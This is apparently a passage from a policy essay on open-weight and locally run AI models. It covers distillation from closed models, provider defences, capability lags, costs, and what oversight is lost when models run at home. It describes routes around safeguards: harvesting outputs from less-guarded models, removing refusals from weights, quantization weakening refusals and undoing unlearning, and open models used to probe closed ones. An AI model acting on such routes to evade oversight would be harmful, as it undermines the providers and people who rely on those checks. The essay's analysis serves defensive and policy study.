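Anthropic alleges that before Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.3, Z.AI researchers had a leading American model solve hacking challenges and used the answers for distillation. Anthropic says they had first tried its own model, Fable, but its cyber safeguards made the results poor, so they switched to models they judged to be less well guarded. If this is accurate, a company extracted hacking skill from a monitored service shortly before publishing weights that anybody can download. Nobody has shown publicly how much of GLM-5.3's ability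 came from this distillation.

### Defences and how well they work

Providers can try to keep distillers from getting accounts. Anthropic looks for signs of networks that resell access, demands proof of identity from suspicious users and bans those who don't provide it. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information about attacks. Bans alone achieve little, because resellers keep spare accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

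Other defences make each account less useful. Automated classifiers flag requests that resemble distillation. The service then blocks them or, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, passes them to a weaker model and tells the user. The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers. Distillers would find the changes hard to notice, but so would innocent customers flagged by mistake.

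Most of the recent effort has gone into hiding the model's reasoning (the working it writes before its final answer) and showing only a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives Anthropic's test results. Student models trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The full reasoning clearly helped more, but a student can apparently do quite well with summaries. How much either group gained depends on what it scored before training.

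Anthropic and OpenAI report large improvements in their defences against distillation. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence suggests its new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarises OpenAI's internal tests, in which attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

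These numbers probably reflect real progress, but both come from the defenders. Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, and OpenAI's testers can only try attacks they have thought of. The independent evidence is less encouraging. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the student trains further.

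The defences can also inconvenience legitimate users and reduce a provider's revenue. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but that could be up to 100,000 a day on a service that handles 100 million. Its new rules restrict editing earlier parts of a conversation, which its support page acknowledges developers have legitimate reasons to do. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to notice when an automated agent is going wrong. Distillers are also paying customers, and Anthropic says it turned away meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. A provider with weaker finances might prefer to keep that revenue, and distillers can move to whichever provider has the weakest defences.

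Another approach is to examine the student after its release. Shi and colleagues assume that an investigator has the student's weights and API access to several possible teachers. Their method generates artificial inputs on which the student is confident, runs them through every model, and picks the teacher whose outputs agree best with the student's. One version of the score is

S = (1/N) · Σ_n 1 / (δ(student(x_n), teacher(x_n)) + ε)

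where δ measures the disagreement on input x_n and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. On ImageNet, the method improved detection accuracy over the strongest earlier approach by 71.2%, and on image generators by 20.0%.

The experiments covered only image models, and identifying a language model's teacher would be harder. A student may learn from several teachers at once, and ordinary web text now contains plenty of chatbot output, so some resemblance to Claude or GPT is weak evidence of distillation. A test that identifies the teacher could still support a lawsuit or sanctions, though it could not undo the student's release.

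### What the provider can see

The monitored API is the best place to catch distillation. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic could recognise a campaign when variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the student model was released, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch.

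Some copying is invisible even on a monitored service. Anthropic says that vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Those conversations would have looked like ordinary use to Anthropic, because the people having them were using Claude for their own purposes.

Once a developer publishes the student's weights, the teacher's provider cannot see how people use them, whether any of the teacher's safeguards survived, or whether others copy the student in turn. Many of the students in these disputes, such as Moonshot's trillion-weight Kimi-K2.5, are too large for a home computer, but DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight model shows that a large open model can itself be a teacher. Anyone with enough rented hardware can likewise distill a smaller model from another company's open weights. They would have the teacher's full probabilities, with no account to ban and no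 hidden reasoning, and could produce a student small enough for a gaming card without sending the original provider any requests.

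## How far behind the best models are those people can run themselves?

Researchers usually describe how far open-weight models trail closed ones as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some score and an open-weight model matching it. Most published figures cover open-weight models of any size, including those that need a server. The lag is longer for models that fit on a gaming graphics card or a laptop, because they have to reach the same score at a smaller size.

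### One gaming card in 2025

In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far models that run on gaming cards lag behind the frontier. It first calculated the largest model each card could hold with 4-bit weights and a conversation of 8,000 tokens, which was about 28 billion weights on Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the RTX 5090. It then compared the best open models under those limits with the best models of any kind on four measures: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (which combines several tests) and LM Arena (where people vote for the better of two answers). For each measure, it drew one trend line through the leading small models and another through the frontier models, and calculated the average distance between the lines.

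Epoch AI summarised the small models' lag as 6 to 12 months, based on gaps of 6.3 months on the index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier, in December 2024. EXAONE also scored close to o1 on MMLU-Pro (82 to o1's 84) and on the index (51 to 52). But by July, the best closed model, xAI's Grok 4, had reached 87% on GPQA Diamond.

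Even if the lag stays the same, the models people can run at home can still improve quickly. GPT-4 scored 31% on the same test in June 2023. Two years later, a graphics card costing under $2,500 could run a model far better at science questions. For tasks GPT-4 could already do, such as writing a fluent scam email, the lag no longer matters.

Epoch AI's size limits are probably about right, or even a little low, though it worries that they are too high for long answers. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise its estimate of the key-value cache from about 6 GiB to 15 GiB. But that estimate assumes an unusually large cache. The typical 32-billion-weight model described earlier, with only 8 key-value heads per layer, would need less than 3 GB at the same length and precision. Epoch AI also left out models that spill over into ordinary memory or use fewer than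 4 bits per weight, and thinks including them would narrow the gap modestly.

A bigger problem is that the comparison is old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, has several newer results for open models of any size but no update to the comparison for gaming cards.

### Open-weight models of any size

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged the best models by around three months on average. Its average for the period since January 2026 is four months, or 8 points on its combined capability index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

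*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measurement. For each major open model, it measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

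When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, open models were only 64 days behind the best models. That lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so it depends partly on when it is measured. Lags at release show no clear trend. They were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 in 2025 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026.

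In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, had extrapolated the shrinking gap on a single index and found that it would reach zero on the day of Raschka's comparison. He didn't take the forecast very seriously. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, he found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

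Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, saw a similar change when it revised its Intelligence Index in October. Tests that are private or have held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, and the gap between the best closed and best open-weight models widened from 3 points to 12. Keeping tests and answers private may not be the only reason, because the company also added tests in which models work through many steps with software tools. On one of these, which consists of scientific research tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34%, and the best model whose weights were already public scored 13%. But Kimi beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test of this kind.

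Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using data from METR, an independent evaluator that measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimates that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla advocates for open-source AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

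The best open-weight models trail in general ability by about three to five months on most public measures, and perhaps by twice as much on private tests. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for cyber capabilities, six to seven months, falls in between. All of these comparisons count from the closed model's public release, but Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

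Few people could run these leading open models at home. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which would take up roughly 620 GB at 4.5 bits each.

### What fits on a personal machine now

In November 2026, three models that fit on a gaming graphics card tied at 20 on the revised Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). The table compares them with other models on the same index, and its two lowest scores come from Artificial Analysis' December 2026 article on MiniCPM5-15B.

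| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Open-weight, fits on a gaming card | 6 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | Open-weight, fits on a gaming card | 11 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (26B), Qwen3.8 27B, Nanbeige4.3-33B | Open-weight, fit on a gaming card | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed, low-cost | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 | Open-weight, larger | 32 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Closed, small | 36 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight, larger | 46 |
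| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed, best in late October | 58 |

The small models are well behind the larger open models and also behind the cheaper closed ones. Converting this gap into months would require scores on the same tests for closed models from 2025. The lag on long tasks could well exceed a year, but nobody seems to have measured it. Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months is better evidence of the lag in answering questions than in working independently for hours.

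Small models are particularly weak at recalling facts, probably because fewer weights can store less information. Artificial Analysis runs a knowledge test that adds points for correct answers and subtracts them for made-up ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, while two small models, MiniCPM5-15B and Qwen3.8 27B, scored −2 and −6. A home user can partly make up for this weakness by giving the model documents or web access.

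The small models do better at programming. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that the model completed 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, more than any other open-weight model with fewer than 100 billion weights. This is the developer's own figure, and other developers may have tuned their models less closely to DeepSWE.

Inkling 2 Mini is also an example of efficiency research that suits home computers especially well. It runs 12 of its 24 layers three times for each token, so it does more computation with the same stored weights. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8 27B needed about 2.8 times as much computation to reach the same index score, even though Inkling 2 Mini wrote 38% more tokens.

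People with expensive laptops have more choice. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, the largest amount available throughout the period from May 2024 to May 2026. Over those two years, the best model's score rose from 10 to 47 on older versions of the Intelligence Index, whose scores are not comparable with those in the table. The article says that intelligence doubled every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on such an index does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10.

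The laptop's 2026 model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, in a file that stores many of its weights in about 2 bits each. If the newer V4.1 Flash, which scores 32 uncompressed, can be compressed in the same way, such a laptop could run it too. It is uncertain how much of that score the compressed model would keep, since 2-bit models often do much worse at long chains of reasoning.

### How quickly models shrink

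Puri instead fixed the score and asked how large a model has to be to reach it. He took his models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For a given date and score, he took the 25th percentile of the sizes of all the models that had exceeded the score. The tenfold fall in a year mentioned earlier is his figure for an average score of 35%.

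Puri compared sizes at 16 bits per weight, so the tenfold reduction does not include quantization. Storing the smaller model at 4.5 bits per weight would cut the memory it needs by a further factor of about 3.6.

The paper is dated January 2026, but its data are older. Epoch AI notes that the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the trend mostly describes 2024, before small reasoning models became common. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%. A tenfold fall at a score of 35% may be a poor guide to how quickly today's much stronger models will shrink.

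Epoch AI's table includes some later examples. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a distilled model with 32 billion weights that scored 62% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. Four months later it released a model with 8 billion weights, a quarter as many, that scored 61% and 74%. In August Tencent released Hunyuan 4B, which is half the size of that second model and also scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. The size needed for about the same GPQA Diamond score thus fell eightfold in under seven months, but the smallest model scored 22 points lower on MMLU-Pro, the broader test. Trends based on a single benchmark can therefore exaggerate how much of a large model's ability fits into a small one.

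### Falling prices and what drives them

The price of using AI has fallen quickly too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer Epoch AI report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year.

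Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. An OpenAI reasoning model reached it in January 2025 at an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. That is a 725-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year, much faster than their average. Prices tend to fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium for it.

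Efficiency research is only one reason for lower prices. Chips improve, and competition forces companies to cut their margins. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes, using prices from April 2024 to late 2025. They fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + ε

where price is the cost of running a whole benchmark, t is time and ε is the error. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ then gives the rate at which the price changes for a fixed score. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

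To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Any company can host such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They then divided the rate at which prices fell by the rate at which hardware got cheaper. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

The approach is reasonable, but the result is approximate. Hosting companies can sell below cost to win customers, and the threefold figure includes any other effect that hardware and competition don't explain. Rates also varied widely around the average. Across all models, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. For software engineering, the data were too sparse to rule out zero progress.

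An earlier estimate from Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Gundlach and colleagues say their figures are lower partly because they counted every token. A reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer because it generates so many tokens.

These studies use API prices, which are a poor guide to the cost of running a model at home. Someone who already owns a computer gains nothing when providers cut their margins or buy better chips. The threefold improvement in algorithms is closer to that person's gain, but it measures computation. At home, the main constraint is usually memory, so Puri's size trend is more relevant, despite its age.

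### Why most people still use a service

For most users, running a model at home doesn't save money. Artificial Analysis calculates that an average task in its index costs $0.15 with GPT-6 Luna, compared with $0.59 with Inkling 2 Mini and $3.53 with Qwen3.8 27B when a company hosts them. Both also score lower than GPT-6 Luna.

Home users avoid the hosting fee, but they have to buy the hardware. Qwen3.8 27B writes about 110,000 tokens per task. An RTX 5090 running it at 4.5 bits per weight could produce at most about 118 tokens per second, so a task would take at least 16 minutes. If the PC draws 600 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power for each task costs about 3 cents. Compared with GPT-6 Luna, the owner saves 12 cents per task but gets worse results. A $2,500 card would pay for itself after about 21,000 tasks, or nearly eight months of continuous work. Running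 many tasks at once would shorten that time considerably, but few individuals have that much work. The strongest reasons to run a model at home are privacy, offline access and freedom from a provider's rules.

Phones and computers have also become more expensive, because AI data centres have bought so much memory that it has become scarce.

The memory shortage is a serious problem for local AI because a machine for running large models needs much more memory than an ordinary PC. Epoch AI's price of under $2,500 for an RTX 5090 dates from 2025 and may now be too low, which would lengthen the payback time. High prices will slow the spread of suitable machines, but people who already own one can still download each new small model for free. Scarce memory gives developers another reason to make models smaller.

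## What oversight is lost when a model runs locally?

People who run a model at home are not bound by a provider's rules, and the provider loses nearly every means of noticing and stopping misuse.

### What a provider can do

A provider that runs a model behind an API can ask customers who they are, check each request and answer, and link a customer's activity over weeks. A single email asking a colleague to pay an invoice looks like office work, but hundreds of them written from the same account under different names suggest fraud.

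A provider that finds misuse can close the account and warn other companies. It can also correct a fault in the model for every customer at once. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope people adopt it. Someone who finds the fault useful will keep the old version.

| Control | Developer's API | Rented server | Own machine |
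|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Yes | Yes, from billing | No |
| Screen requests and answers | Yes | Normally no | No |
| Link activity over time | Yes, including content | Only payments and hardware use | No |
| Ban the user | Yes | Yes, from that company's servers | No |
| Warn other companies | Yes | Yes, but usually with little evidence | No |
| Correct a fault for everyone | Yes | No | No |

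A company that rents out servers can cut off a customer, but it usually won't know that it should unless someone outside complains. If a company hosts an open-weight model behind its own API, it can screen and ban customers, but they can run the same weights elsewhere.

Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect substitutes. Developers can study abuse of similar closed models to guess what people do with the open ones, and they can watch for altered copies on public hosting sites. These methods may reveal a new kind of misuse, but they will rarely identify the person behind it.

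A private copy of a model can also help someone attack a monitored service. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Looking for those weaknesses in the closed model directly would be harder, because its provider might notice.

### What remains inside the model

A local model still has whatever its developer trained into it, including a tendency to refuse harmful requests. But people who have the weights can remove trained refusals and share the altered model.

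Safeguards can also be removed from closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and argues that restricting open weights therefore leaves the underlying weakness in place. That is a fair point about the model, but a company that sells fine-tuning can still inspect the training examples, screen the fine-tuned model's answers and shut that model down.

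Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to stop someone determined to misuse it. The refusals may still stop someone who downloads the model and uses it unmodified, so it matters whether compression accidentally weakens them.

### What quantization does to refusals

Whether quantization weakens a model's refusals depends on the method, the model and the number of bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In ten of these, the quality of the model's ordinary answers held up or improved, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The worst case, a 4-bit version of the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 made with GPTQ, would have passed a check that looked only at the quality of its answers.

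Seven of the ten were 4-bit models made with GPTQ or AWQ, another popular method. The llama.cpp formats that most home users download did much better. In the four formats with roughly 4 to 8 bits, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points, as judged by an AI model. The largest change was 8 points at about 3 bits and 16 points at about 2 bits.

Quantization can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three models of 3 to 4 billion weights with their 4-bit and 8-bit versions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of adversarial prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in a similar style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen2.5-3B instead gave more harmful answers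 at 4 bits, rising from 18.0% to 24.2% in a stress test that makes refusing harder. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change, and neither did any of the 8-bit versions.

To find out why the directions differed, Kaya treated quantization as adding an error E to the original weights W and built a series of models with weights

W + aE

Setting a = 1 gives the 4-bit model, and a = −1 reverses every rounding error. The estimated change in behaviour grew roughly in proportion to a and changed sign when the error did. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero. The change therefore depends on which weights round up and which round down, and neither the number of bits nor the loss in general ability predicts it. Kaya concludes that people should compare each quantized model with its original, and use 8 bits when they have enough memory.

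Compressing the key-value cache, which holds the conversation, gives a clearer pattern. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how often models refused 320 harmful requests, in percent:

| Model | 16-bit cache | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
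| Mistral-7B | 35.6 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 18.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5 | 38.4 | 35.9 | 6.6 |

Quantizing a model to 4 bits barely changes how often it refuses harmful requests, but at 2 bits refusals collapse. Compression that severe probably damages the answers too, so a misuser would get less useful help than the drop in refusals suggests.

With a good method, even quantizing a model to 2 bits need not make it less safe. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) found that one codebook method kept a Llama model's safety roughly stable at 2 bits, although a Mistral model's safety declined more.

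These studies all used small or fairly old models, and most relied on AI judges. The best guess is that refusals in a downloaded 4-bit llama.cpp file of a popular model work about as well as the original's.

### What distillation does to refusals

Distillation changes a student's weights much more than rounding does, and it can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already refused most harmful requests and distilled larger models into them using ordinary instructions. The Llama student's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 12.2% to 39.8% on one benchmark, and the Gemma student's rose from 16.0% to 51.4% on another.

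The format of the training text made a large difference. When Budathoki and colleagues left out the special markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's, the Gemma student reached only 19.2%. The Qwen student scored 17.8% on the first benchmark, compared with 17.7% before and 30.8% with the markers. But the Llama student still rose to 29.8% without them, and the students also learned less from the plain format.

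Deliberately distilling safe behaviour can also backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models became less safe after being trained on a teacher model's safe answers to harmful requests in several languages.

Other experiments had better results. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a distilled DeepSeek model became 25.3% safer after training on data from a Qwen model, but its reasoning got worse. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled reasoning models leaked private information in 49.7% of cases under one kind of attack, compared with 96.5% for ordinary chat models. The distilled models also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, while the ordinary models refused almost none.

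These results suggest that a student model does not reliably inherit its teacher's safeguards or keep its own. A developer who cares about refusals has to test the student and probably retrain it, which someone copying a competitor's model may not bother to do.

### Removing knowledge after training

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge is safer than one that has it but refuses to share it. Some developers therefore try unlearning, which means training a finished model to forget particular material.

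Quantization can undo unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities. At full precision, the models retained on average 21% of the material they were supposed to forget, and after 4-bit quantization they retained 83%.

They attribute this to how slightly these methods change each weight. In the earlier example, where grid points are 0.1 apart, a change from 0.23 to 0.22 disappears because both values round to 0.2. Quantizing the unlearned model therefore produces almost the same model as quantizing the original.

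Those tests used news articles and Harry Potter novels. *KUDA* (2026) describes a newer unlearning method and tests it on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. After quantization to 8 and 4 bits, its models' ability to use that knowledge was about as low as at full precision. So quantization reverses some kinds of unlearning and leaves others mostly intact.

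Surviving quantization is a fairly weak test of unlearning, because people can also try to retrain a model on the removed material. Distillation can help defend against this. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that a model that had unlearned something still relearned it quickly. They then distilled that model into a new student with random initial weights, which copied the teacher's behaviour but not the hidden traces in its weights. The student relearned much more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

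Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + αβN

Here θ_unlearned is the teacher's weights, N is random noise and β sets the noise's strength. Raising α from 0 towards 1 erases more of the old weights, which makes relearning harder but means that repairing the student takes more computation. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation.

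Those experiments used tiny models, with Korean or multiplication as the material to unlearn. On Gemma-2-2B, a real but small model, the method slowed the relearning of weapons knowledge but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Still, many companies already distill their models to save money, and unlearning the dangerous material first would add little to the cost.

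### Leaving dangerous material out of training

The most direct approach is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a dataset and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text, and they did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences for open weights.

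Even if developers filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, the model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it in a document or through web search. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, so developers can't be sure what to remove.

Removing only some of the biology from a model's training data may achieve nothing. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous biology text and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared the larger model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about the same general ability but had not had its biology data halved. The two did about equally well on biology tests.

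Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the public still got a model much more capable of hacking.

It is also unclear how much hacking knowledge Moonshot removed. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot removed material only from that later stage, the model still has whatever the base had learned about hacking. The 81% was also measured before anyone outside Moonshot could retrain the model, so it may understate what people can get from the weights. Hacking is especially hard to filter because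 it draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Scores like Moonshot's describe a model as its developer released it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not build such a model from scratch but had expert staff, good data and millions of dollars for computation. They then did what such an attacker might do to the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which a well-equipped home PC can run.

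For "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI researchers made a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. They trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with access to a command line. They then compared it with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

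The extra training helped considerably in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser. Human experts were better at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

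Training the model on 264 practice hacking challenges made little difference. It scored below o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but did not advance the frontier. They gave malicious training to gpt-oss but not to the open models they compared it with, which made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous than it was. However, a real attacker might have found better training data or tools than OpenAI did.

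The conclusion was reasonable in August 2025, but it is weak evidence about today's open models. The hacking result is probably the most outdated, because the model failed mainly at working through long tasks, and models have since improved at that. The biology baseline has also changed. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025. If open models trail closed ones by less than a year, as most measurements suggest, some have probably reached a similar level by now.

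Few other developers have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have reported such a test before release. Both Wallace et al. and Tse et al. warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

### Why compute thresholds miss small models

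Laws could require such tests, but they mostly select models by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

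A model with 32 billion weights would have to train on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. With 20 trillion tokens, it would use 3.8 × 10^24. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its abilities and reach, but only case by case.

Distillation makes training computation an even worse guide to ability. The AI Act counts computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, but a teacher's answers add little to the total. Generating a billion tokens with a teacher that uses 100 billion weights per token takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, or 0.002% of the threshold. Unless the total also includes the teacher's own training, it will not distinguish the student from any other small model.

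Compressing someone else's model also creates few duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Quantization uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered distilled models. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computation to train, and to models distilled from these if their own computation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, which defines frontier models by the 10^26 threshold alone and has no separate clause for distilled ones.

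Even the original $5 million clause would have missed the models that matter most here. It would have covered a large company's distilled flagship, but not a student model that somebody made to run on a gaming card. Fine-tuning an existing 32-billion-weight model on a billion tokens of a teacher model's answers takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, which costs hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars on rented hardware.

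Puri estimates that five ordinary uses of AI each need more computation than any of the misuse campaigns he modelled, so lowering the thresholds enough to stop those campaigns would restrict legitimate users first. He calculates that the computation used for one biomedical study, which predicted the structures of 559 proteins, could instead produce hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

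His numbers don't fully support the claim. His disinformation campaign consists of 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each, written by models with 2 to 30 billion weights. At two operations per weight per token, that takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations. The protein study takes 10^17 to 10^18, a higher range that partly overlaps with the campaign's, and training a recommendation system takes 10^18 to 10^19. But he estimates that a day of call-centre transcription takes at most 10^14 and a day of screening emails for phishing at most 10^15, both well below the disinformation campaign.

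The overlap still supports his main argument, because no limit on computation could separate the campaigns from ordinary work. The largest version of the disinformation campaign needs less than a ten-millionth of the computation set by the EU's threshold. The threshold would not apply to the campaign anyway, because it counts only the computation used in training.

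## Have misusers moved to local models?

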